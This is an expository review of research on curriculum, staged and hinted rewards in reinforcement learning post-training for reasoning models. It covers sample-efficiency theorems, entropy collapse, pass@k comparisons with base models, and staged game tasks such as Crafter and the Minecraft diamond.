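A training set may not contain a suitable range of lengths. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies two ways to create that range from a single hard task. A depth-increasing curriculum first rewards the correct result after one step, then after two, and so on. A hint-decreasing curriculum gives the model most of a correct solution to finish, then gradually provides less of it.

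The general condition concerns the number of samples needed. Suppose learning a task directly takes N samples, and a curriculum divides it into L stages that each take about the L-th root of N. With four stages of 64 samples each, the curriculum takes 256 samples, while direct training takes 64⁴, or about 17 million. It is harder to determine when a real task can be divided this evenly.

Bu and colleagues answer it for a transformer that picks one of about d earlier tokens at each step and combines it with the current result. The model already knows how to combine them, and at first it picks uniformly among the permitted tokens. For a task with k steps plus a decision to stop, the theorem gives these sample counts, without logarithmic factors:

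- Direct training on the final answer takes at least d^(2k+2).
- Either curriculum takes at most (k + 1) · d².

Picking the right token raises the expected reward by only about 1/d, so each stage of the curriculum takes about d² samples. With direct training, the first pick affects the reward only if all the later picks are also right, so its average effect is far smaller.

They tested this on a parity task with eight input bits, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones among three secret bits is odd or even. With either curriculum, the model learned the task from 76 samples, while direct training needed about 1.6 million. The directly trained model's attention layer also learned false connections between steps, because a response that uses the wrong bits still gives the right answer half the time.

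The lower bound applies only to direct training with a single gradient step, whereas the curricula take one step per stage. It doesn't cover direct training over many small steps or other algorithms, and Bu and colleagues note that methods such as Gaussian elimination can solve parity problems with far fewer samples. They also prove a result for any adaptive search that looks for the correct sequence of steps without changing the base model. A search that can check only final answers needs at least about d^(2k) checks, while one that can check intermediate results needs at most about (k + 1) · d². When they tested both on the same parity task, the first took 251,410 checks and the second took 1,410.

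### Revealing less of a known solution

One schedule of hints rarely suits every problem in a dataset. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdaBack, which adjusts the hint separately for each problem and requires a dataset with worked solutions.

The method searches for the shortest hint that still lets the model succeed often enough. Suppose it reveals the first 60 percent of a solution. If the model's average reward over several attempts reaches a set threshold, the next hint for that problem reveals a randomly chosen share of the solution between 0 and 60 percent. If not, the next hint reveals more than 60 percent.

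If a solution has 16 steps and the model gets each right with probability 1/2, it needs about 65,000 attempts on average to produce a complete solution. With all but the last step revealed, it needs two on average. Once the model has learned the last step, the method can hide the one before it as well, and so on. The model learns the steps from last to first, the opposite of the order on the staged bit ladder.

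Amani and colleagues use a task called the chain of parities to argue that AdaBack can succeed where both supervised training and ordinary reinforcement learning fail. The input is a list of L bits. For each input bit Xᵢ, the model writes a free bit Yᵢ and then a check bit

Zᵢ = Zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Yᵢ ⊕ Xᵢ

where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same, and Z₀ is 0. The argument has three parts:

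1. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails because a random response gets every check bit right with probability 2⁻ᴸ.
2. Supervised training has to learn a parity of three bits. Theory suggests that gradient descent needs on the order of L² examples for this, so a dataset whose size is roughly proportional to L is too small.
3. With AdaBack, the model at first writes only the last pair of bits, and a random guess is right half of the time. Over several attempts, it finds both valid endings, one for each value of the free bit. Comparing them reveals that flipping Y flips Z. The model then only has to learn a parity of two bits, which takes about L examples.

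Amani and colleagues call this argument simplified, and it is not a full proof. They trained the language model Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 examples with L = 16. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 iterations. With supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, its reward stayed at 0.1, which it earned only for using the right format. With R3, an earlier method that mixes hints of all lengths from the start, its reward reached 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

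The gains on math problems were smaller. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems. One variant writes all numbers in base 7, and another joins two problems into one. DeepScaleR is a harder collection. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters:

| Problems | Model size | Supervised, then ordinary RL | AdaBack from the base model | Supervised, then AdaBack |
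|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 billion | 72.7 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Base-7 GSM8K | 1 billion | 14.4 | 18.4 | 24.5 |
| Joined GSM8K | 3 billion | 42.7 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 3 billion | 9.1 | 10.6 | 12.5 |

AdaBack did not help Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, where ordinary reinforcement learning already solved nearly all the training problems within a few hundred iterations. R3 was slightly better than AdaBack on GSM8K, where line breaks divide the solutions neatly into steps.

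### Choosing problems automatically

Hints require solutions, but a learner can also use the checker to decide which problems to attempt more often. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse an algorithm that does this with boosting, which combines several mediocre models into an accurate one. In each round, the checker identifies problems that the current models get wrong, and a new model trains mainly on those. The final answer is the one most of the models give.

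The theorem assumes that each problem has one correct answer, that the class of models contains a perfect one, and that the reference policy produces the correct reasoning for every problem with probability at least 1/C. Let D be a measure of the complexity of the model class, and ε the permitted error rate. Without automatic selection, a standard method generates about DC/ε responses. With it, the number is about

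D · C + D/ε

For D = 100, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm needs 110,000 responses instead of 10 million. It needs correct solutions for only about D problems in each round, so it searches through C responses much less often. For the remaining problems, it only has to check the answers of models it has already trained.

This makes high accuracy easier to reach, but it doesn't make an impossible problem solvable. If the reference policy almost never solves a problem, C is very large and the algorithm effectively drops the problem. Some practical systems use a simpler version of the same idea. DAPO, for example, leaves out problems that the model solves on every attempt or on none.

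In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider problems beyond the reference policy's reach. The task is again to track a state through many steps, but here the learner doesn't know the rule for a single step. The reference policy can handle short blocks of steps, so the algorithm generates attempts at the first block until the checker accepts the resulting state, then starts the second block from that state.

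Suppose a problem has 100 steps, and the reference policy gets a block of ten right with probability 1/4. If the blocks are independent, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. Solving the blocks one at a time takes about 40 attempts in total. The algorithm trains a model on these blocks and applies it ten times in a row. For the whole chain to fail at most a quarter of the time, each block can fail at most one time in 40, and boosting provides this extra accuracy.

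This requires a checker that can evaluate the state at the end of any block, not just the final answer. The same rule must also apply at every step, and the current state must contain everything later steps depend on. Long addition roughly meets these conditions, but most mathematical proofs do not.

### Rewarding every step

The most direct remedy is to score every step. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia et al., 2026) studies functions that depend on k of d input bits and can be computed by combining values two at a time. With k = 8, the model first combines the eight relevant bits into four results, then two, then one.

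The step-level reward compares each result with the correct one for the inputs the model used, even if those inputs were wrong, so a mistake at the first level does not prevent useful feedback at the second. This resembles the additive bit ladder.

Lyu and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can learn the whole chain in a single large gradient update if, at each step, the average gradient is larger for the relevant inputs than for the irrelevant ones. They verify this condition for parity, AND (all the relevant bits must be on), and OR (at least one must be on). The transformer is restricted from the start so that each level can use only results from the level directly below it, which makes learning easier.

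When only the final answer is rewarded, the gradient can depend very little on the target function. For parity functions of d bits, its variance across possible targets is at most M/2ᵈ, where M limits the size of the model's own gradient. With 30 bits, that is about a billionth of M, so the learner gets almost no information from the gradient about which parity is correct.

Scoring every step removes the staging only if the score for a step doesn't depend on the steps before it. In supervised training without the correct earlier steps as input, the training data fix the right result for every level in advance, so feedback on a later level is useful only after the model gets the earlier ones right. Lyu and colleagues prove that training can learn one level per update in this case, so eight relevant bits take three updates. Reinforcement learning can also become step-by-step if its reward compares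 each result with an answer fixed in advance.

### What carries over between one reward and a set of tasks

If the tasks share what the policy has to learn, as in the mixed-length bit ladder, the policy learns in the same order as under a staged reward, but each attempt provides less information. A staged reward shows how many bits were right before the first mistake, while an attempt at one task from the set shows only success or failure. Once the first nine bits are certain, every attempt under the staged reward tests the tenth bit, compared with one in ten attempts in the mixed set.

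The limit on fixed sampling also applies here, since adding short tasks does not make a random policy any more likely to solve the ten-bit task. The short tasks help because the policy improves on them and applies what it has learned to the longer ones. Hints can replace this improvement. Given the first nine correct bits, even a random policy gets the tenth right half the time. Hints would also help with a nested reward if someone could supply the opening of the best response, because the policy would then start inside a deep cell.

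Nishikawa and Suzuki's observation counts do not apply here because they depend on the stage weights shrinking, whereas the hardest task in a set can give as much reward as the easiest. Their model also assumes that rewards for different prompts are unrelated, so no choice or ordering of prompts could produce a curriculum in it.

The plateau bounds do not transfer to nested rewards either, because they rely on one attention layer used for every length. In a nested reward, practice on an early stage helps with a later one only by bringing the policy to the right cell. However, the average rewards of unfinished responses still guide the learner towards the next cell, while an outcome-only reward gives no guidance between one solvable length and the next.

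## How early rewards can stop a policy from finding later stages

On-policy training moves a policy towards behaviour that already earns high reward. This helps when the reward is nested, because the later stages unlock from that behaviour. If the next stage unlocks from different behaviour, training moves the policy away from it.

Suppose a policy chooses between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Option B gives 0.5 and leads to a second choice, which gives another 1 if the policy gets it right. If the policy gets the second choice right with probability q, the average reward from B is 0.5 + q, so B beats A only when q is above 1/2. An untrained policy gets it right a tenth of the time and averages 0.6 from B, while a policy that has mastered the second choice earns 1.5.

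A learner that takes the option with the higher average reward therefore settles on A and stops visiting B. It never gets the practice that would make B the better option, so it keeps earning 1 when it could earn 1.5. Its reward curve rises and levels off, as it would in successful training.

The actor-critic algorithm of Nishikawa and Suzuki could fail in the same way. A scores 1 and B scores 0.6, averaged over random completions. If the reference policy picks both equally often, the Gibbs policy for these scores at a temperature of 0.05 picks B about once in 3,000 attempts. Generation would then stop before the second choice with a probability threshold of 0.1.

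### How long the policy stays away

A policy gradient method changes its mind more gradually. Let p be the probability of choosing B, and give each choice its own parameter, as in the bit ladder. The expected reward is 1 + p(q − 1/2), and the gradients are

- p(1 − p)(q − 1/2) on the first choice
- p · q(1 − q) on the second choice

While q is below 1/2, training makes B less likely. It also improves the second choice, but more and more slowly, because that gradient shrinks with p. With exact gradients and small steps, the following quantity stays constant throughout training:

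log(p/(1 − p)) + p/(1 − p) − 1/(2q(1 − q))

Setting q to 1/2 gives the lowest value that p reaches. The table starts from p = 1/2 and uses a step size of 0.1.

| Initial success rate at the second choice | Lowest probability of B | Steps until B is worth as much as A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.34 | about 170 |
| 10% | 0.067 | about 950 |
| 5% | 0.0005 | about 100,000 |
| 1% | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | about 10²² |

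A policy trained with exact gradients always returns to B eventually, but one trained with gradients estimated from attempts may not. With an initial success rate of 5 percent, B becomes as rare as one attempt in 1,900, and with 1 percent it disappears from the data. A modest difference in initial skill can therefore determine whether learning is briefly delayed or permanently stalled.

### Probability attracted to mediocre outputs

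Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this kind of stall for a policy that chooses among complete outputs. In the simplest case, each output y has its own score, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Under exact policy gradients, the logit grows at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's current average reward. The difference r(y) − V is the output's advantage. An output is mediocre if its reward is above the initial average but below the maximum.

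Because the factor π(y) scales each output's update, a policy can reinforce a common mediocre output faster than a rare excellent one. Suppose the best output earns 1 and has a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.2, and the rest earn −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best output has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42, but the mediocre output's logit grows about 17 times as fast.

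Shang and colleagues prove that the best output can keep losing probability until the policy almost always produces the mediocre one. The gradient is then close to zero, so the policy takes a long time to learn the best output. If the best output starts with probability s, the time to reach a near-optimal reward is at least a constant times s^(−14/13). If the mediocre output instead receives the lowest reward, the time is at most a constant times 1/s. The ratio of the two times is therefore at least a constant times (1/s)^(1/13), which grows without limit as s shrinks, but slowly. Their simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 showed the same pattern, with longer delays for smaller s.

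An incorrect reward can therefore help. If a designer gave option A a reward of only 0.4, B would look better from the first attempt, and the policy would then learn the second choice. A wrong score barely matters for an output that the policy almost never produces. Scoring a bad output as mediocre is harmful even if the best output still scores higher, because the policy can stall at the mediocre score.

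Whether early rewards help or hinder learning depends on what a partly successful response has in common with a fully successful one. Partial credit speeds up learning on the staged bit ladder because a string with five correct bits already contains the first half of the solution, whereas option A contains no part of option B. Shang and colleagues find that a mediocre output need not block the best one when the policy represents the two similarly, but that the policy may never reach the best output when their representations point in opposing directions.

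They also tested partial credit on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt asked for a response that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the initial rates were similar, both rewards usually worked. But in some cases with very different initial rates, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial rates alone don't determine which reward works better.

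### Interference between skills

Each choice in the A and B example has its own parameter, but choices in a neural network share parameters, so learning one skill can damage another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how this damage combines with on-policy sampling to produce plateaus in learning.

Ray interference occurs only when parts of the objective pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions and the policy learns slowly about whatever it does badly. On-policy sampling causes this slow learning because a policy that rarely succeeds at something collects few useful examples of it.

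Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a reward of 1 for the action that matches the situation. Besides a separate parameter for each situation, the policy has a shared bias towards one of the actions, which helps in one situation and hurts in the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the success rates in the two situations, J₁ changes at the rate

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

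and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. The first term is the policy's own progress and the second is the interference. At J₁ = 0.1 and J₂ = 0.3, J₂ rises at a rate of 0.069 while J₁ falls at 0.003. Schaul and colleagues call this winner-take-all. By the time the policy has almost mastered the second situation, it may be worse at the first than when it started. At J₁ = 0.01 and J₂ = 0.99, total reward grows about 640 times more slowly than when both rates are 0.5.

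In simulations that started from a success rate of about 0.1, a fifth of the on-policy runs went through a plateau where progress fell to 0.00001 or less. The plateaus vanished when each situation had its own parameters or when a uniformly random policy collected the data. With eight situations, the policy often learned the later situations one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

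These were small bandit problems, and Schaul and colleagues note that many large agents show no plateaus. All the situations were also available from the start instead of unlocking in sequence. But if a misleading reward and shared parameters occur together, practising A could make the policy worse at B's second choice, and recovery would take longer than the table above shows.

### Loss of entropy

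Researchers who train language models usually watch for premature concentration by measuring entropy, which is −Σ π(a) log π(a) over the possible next tokens a. Entropy is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens, 0.33 for a 90–10 split and 0 when one token is certain. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

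The reason follows from the definition. If a small update changes each token's logit, the entropy changes by approximately

−Cov(log π(a), change in the logit of a)

where the covariance is over tokens sampled from the policy. Entropy therefore falls when training raises the logits of tokens that are already likely. Suppose a policy picks one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. If the common one is correct, an update lowers entropy, and if the rare one is correct, an update raises it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which explains the steady decline.

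They also fitted a curve to downstream performance R and entropy H:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b come from the data. According to this curve, a model loses entropy as its performance improves, and its performance cannot exceed b − a, the value it reaches when its entropy is zero.

Later experiments do not support such a strict limit. Jin, Gao and colleagues kept a model's entropy near its initial value in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), and the model's accuracy on competition problems still rose throughout training. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, yet the resulting 3- and 7-billion-parameter models still solved 61 and 71 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

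Some of the decline also comes from the training algorithm. GRPO and similar methods use clipping, which stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set ratio. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the limit on increases raised entropy and removing the limit on decreases lowered it. The first result makes sense because the limit on increases mostly affects rare tokens that turned out well.

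Entropy is also a poor guide to whether a policy has missed a stage. A policy that chooses B 7 percent of the time has the same entropy on that choice, about 0.25, as one that chooses it 93 percent of the time. On-policy sampling is effective under a nested reward because the policy concentrates its choices, so low entropy is a problem only if the policy has concentrated on the wrong ones.

### Do trained models go beyond their base models?

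If training stalls in this way, a language model could become more accurate on average while losing solutions that the base model (the model before reward training) occasionally found. Researchers usually test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, such as 1024, the measure is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

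*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base and trained models on mathematics, programming and visual problems using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 declined.

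Lucky guesses could inflate these figures, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such questions in GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes solutions the base model can already produce more likely, without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

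Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the models they started from. He split each gain in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is answering before the token limit.
- Reliability is being right more often once finished.
- Reach is solving problems that the starting model got wrong in eight finished attempts, minus the reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and math problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the difference held up for about five of them (3.5 percent). The starting model had only eight attempts at each problem, which would tend to inflate these figures, so the small result is more convincing. But all 20 models started from ones that could already reason at length, so training may have had less to add. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*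 (2026) gives a similar result for short training of a smaller model. After training, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems it had previously missed, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by known rules, so they could check every step. They then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol within 256 tokens. On the two hardest levels, the model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each before this reward training, but could solve such problems within 16 attempts afterward.

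It did so by merging several rewriting steps into one valid step. These merged steps became common only after thousands of updates. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved results sooner but then levelled off, partly because the model also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in those attempts. The result also held for Qwen3-4B when simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while before training it rarely solved any within 1,024.

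In both experiments, the problems were hard mainly because ordinary solutions did not fit within the token limit. With more tokens, the starting models might have solved some of them step by step, and Yang would then count part of the gain as finishing. The merged steps were still new behavior, and Qwen3-4B used one kind of merged step correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, even though no training problem had required it.

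The evidence on tool use is weaker. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave models 64 attempts with up to five rounds of search. In each of two groups of search questions, five problems became solvable after training and one stopped being solvable. On MATH-500, which was not part of the training data, three problems became solvable and three stopped being solvable, so chance could explain much of the net gain of four in each search group.

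A falling pass@k can also hide gains on some problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved frequently could lower pass@256.

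### What staging predicts about this dispute

The staged-reward picture predicts either outcome, depending on which problems the model trains on. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. It has a 64 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts (k = 1,024), but a group of eight training attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of containing a success. Training will therefore mostly raise the success rate on problems the model already solves fairly often, and may make the rare solution rarer. In Yang's training run on an 8-billion-parameter model, reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had sampled a success on it.

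Training should produce gains beyond the base model when easier problems train the steps that harder ones need, as when training mixes short and long tasks. Suppose the base model completes each step of a 20-step problem 50 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about one in a million, so it would probably fail even with 1,024 attempts. Raising the success rate per step to 95 percent would raise the chance of a full solution to 36 percent, even though the base model could already perform every step some of the time.

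In Abdulsalam and colleagues' training set, sixty percent of the problems had ordinary solutions that fit within the limit, and the rest had solutions that were one or two steps too long. The improvement extended to levels that training never included. The original model developed merged steps only if its earlier training had contained simplifying steps in sequence, and seeing about as many of them in isolation was not enough.

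### Stronger regularization

A stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps B in the data, but it also prevents the policy from fully using what it learns. The table gives the best regularized policy for the A and B example, with a reference policy that chooses B half the time and gets the second choice right a tenth of the time.

| Penalty strength ρ | Probability of B | Success rate at the second choice | Average reward |
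|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.9996 | 1.47 |

At ρ = 1, the policy visits B often but earns less than it would by always choosing A. With a weaker penalty, the optimal policy earns much more, but the policy is more likely to stop visiting B during training, before it reaches that optimum.

The evidence from language models does not favour the penalty either. Yue and colleagues added one with a strength of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. They tested only this one weak setting, so stronger penalties could still help. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that some researchers credit the penalty with preserving entropy, while others find it negligible or counterproductive for reasoning.

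### Concentrating more slowly

Lowering the temperature more slowly gives a policy time to practise the second choice. With scores of 1 for A and 0.6 for B, a Gibbs policy with a uniform reference visits B on average 269 times in 1,000 attempts at a temperature of 0.4, 18 times at 0.1 and less than once at 0.05. This helps only if the policy gets the second choice right more than half the time before the temperature drops. A schedule based on shrinking stage weights, like Nishikawa and Suzuki's, includes no check for this.

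In language models, the closest tests are methods that keep entropy from falling. Jin and colleagues compared many of them on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives averages over five sets of math problems, in percent:

| Training method | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | not given | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| GRPO, only tokens with advantage ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
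| GRPO, only tokens with advantage ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Higher clipping limit on increases | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Bonus whenever entropy falls below its initial value | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| Less weight on positive advantages when entropy is low | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |

Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov skips updates on some of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The methods that kept entropy higher all had a better pass@64 than plain GRPO, but their accuracy was within about two or three points of GRPO's. Restoring randomness after training is less effective. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

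KL-Cov, which penalizes updates on such tokens instead of skipping them, has had mixed results. Cui and colleagues' *Recipe* (2025), a page for the training library verl, reports that it raised average scores from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, it was 1.5 points less accurate than GRPO. In one long run with Clip-Cov in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps. Responses ran to the token limit and almost every attempt failed, which left little reward to help the model recover.

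### Exploration bonuses

A bonus for rarely tried actions can address the problem in the example. It must be worth more than 0.4 at first to make B look better than A, and must last until the policy gets the second choice right half of the time. The theory of regularized learning supports using bonuses at low temperatures, where greedy sampling can keep choosing a poor action.

There is much less evidence from large models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that favor rare or varied answers. These methods reduced the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. However, varied final answers do not necessarily come from varied early decisions, and that early variety is what matters when a promising first step earns less reward than its alternative.

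Random actions are a cruder substitute. If 10 percent of first choices are random, the policy still visits B in at least 5 percent of attempts. Schaul and colleagues show that this much randomness lets a policy keep learning about actions it would otherwise almost never take. Random actions would probably help a language model less, because a single random token rarely starts a sensible new line of reasoning.

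### Returning to earlier promising states

A learner can also start some attempts just after B, which removes the competition with A. With exact gradients and the same step size as before, the second choice then reaches a success rate of one half in about 130 steps instead of 950. Starting partway through is easy with language models, because they can continue from any saved opening. But the rule for selecting which openings to save has to account for what might follow them as well as their scores, because selecting by score alone would favor A.

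Worked solutions or a stronger model can supply the opening steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond a model's limit, adds teacher guidance on those problems, and then continues reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Some of the gain may come from the teacher's knowledge rather than practice at later stages.

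Yang got less encouraging results when he tried five ways of giving a model the physical setup of problems it almost never solved. The help changed the model's behavior during training, but he could not show that the model did better on new problems without help than one trained with plain reinforcement learning. Two released models trained with similar help, QuestA and KnowRL, had a net reach of at most 1.8 points. Hints can bring a policy to a later stage during training, but the policy also has to learn to reach that stage without them.

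## Experiments on agents trained in staged tasks

In a game whose goals have prerequisites, an agent has to reach each stage through its own play, and researchers can record how often it does so over the course of training. The games below test the main claims about which stages an agent finds, in what order, and how much training this takes. None of them has a nested reward in the strict sense, because their rewards jump by whole points and do not shrink in a fixed way from stage to stage.

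### Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. It has 22 achievements, and each gives 1 point the first time the agent completes it in an episode. Some achievements must come before others. For example, the agent cannot collect stone without a wood pickaxe. The agent also gains 0.1 points when its health rises and loses 0.1 when it falls.

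In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained one agent for 100 billion steps with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent completed each of eight achievements on the way to a diamond.

| Achievement | 131,000 steps | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
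|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 44.4 | 89.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Place table | 7.0 | 63.7 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make wood pickaxe | 0 | 18.3 | 84.5 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Collect stone | 0 | 1.6 | 76.8 | 97.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make stone pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 20.9 | 92.8 | 98.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Collect iron | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 76.5 | 93.4 | 98.3 | 100 |
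| Make iron pickaxe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 74.4 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Collect diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.9 | 30.5 | 41.7 |

The first column shows results after only two policy updates, when the agent still acted almost at random. A fixed policy like this would provide plenty of data about wood, a little about tables and almost none about iron. The trained agent reached the achievements in the order listed, and each began to appear as the ones before it became common.

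The time per stage grew much faster than the theory would suggest. All achievements give the same reward, so the later ones are no harder to distinguish from noise. But the agent's success rate passed 50 percent within a million steps for collecting wood, within 100 million for making a stone pickaxe and within a billion for making an iron pickaxe, and it never passed 50 percent for collecting a diamond. The later stages are also harder in themselves. Among episodes in which the agent had an iron pickaxe, the share in which it also collected a diamond rose from 2 percent at 100 million steps to 44 percent at the end. Eating a plant requires only two earlier steps, collecting a sapling and planting it, but the agent managed it in just 53 percent of the final episodes because the plant first has to ripen.

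This was a single run, and the percentages in the last column appear to be based on 36 episodes. The order of the achievements is therefore much more reliable than the exact times.

Naderi and colleagues also tested the agent's critic on 3,483 situations just before the agent collected a diamond, comparing each with versions that lacked the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both. In 95.6 percent of cases, the critic predicted the most future reward for the situation that contained both. Its rankings could be erratic before the agent had ever completed an achievement, and became more accurate as the agent started to succeed. This fits the idea that a critic can learn about a stage only after the policy reaches it.

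The run also shows how other rewards can interfere with a late stage. Once the agent has collected the easy achievements, few rewards remain. Losing a health point subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and regaining it later adds back slightly less because of discounting. Walking into lava ends the episode without that loss. In 10,000 test episodes with the agent from 10 billion steps, 69 percent ended in lava, as did 64 percent of those in which it had not found a diamond. Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying. This agent did not end episodes this way and was much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants. The penalty contains no information about where diamonds are, so exploration was not the only obstacle.

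The full version of the game, Craftax, is much harder. It has nine floors instead of one, according to *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026). Agents never achieved many of Craftax's goals in the experiments of *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026).

### The Minecraft diamond

Minecraft has a similar chain in a three-dimensional world. *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (2026) describes the ObtainDiamond competition task, in which the agent has 15 minutes of play to earn rewards for milestones such as logs, planks, pickaxes, iron and finally a diamond.

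*ARM-FM* (2025) tested such milestone rewards in Craftium, a similar game. PPO made almost no progress when rewarded only for the diamond, but it learned the whole sequence of wood, stone, iron and diamond with extra rewards from an automatically generated reward machine. This resembles the difference between the outcome-only and staged bit ladders. However, the reward machine also encodes which steps lead to a diamond, which an agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had to discover.

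*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to learn to collect diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. Earlier agents had learned to do so by playing the game. Dreamer 4 learns from 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict what will happen on screen after each action. It then practises inside this predictive model, called a world model, without interacting with the real game.

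In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 reached each milestone up to the stone pickaxe more than 90 percent of the time. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent of episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. A vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent. Reinforcement learning inside the world model improved on imitation more at the harder milestones, as the theory of on-policy sampling would predict.

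This result is consistent with the limit on fixed sampling, even though the recordings never change. The limit concerns data that rarely reach the later stages, and the people in these recordings had already reached them. A fixed sequence of prompts also led Dreamer 4 through the intermediate tasks during testing. The experiment therefore shows that on-policy practice helps with deep stages, but not that the agent can find them without help.

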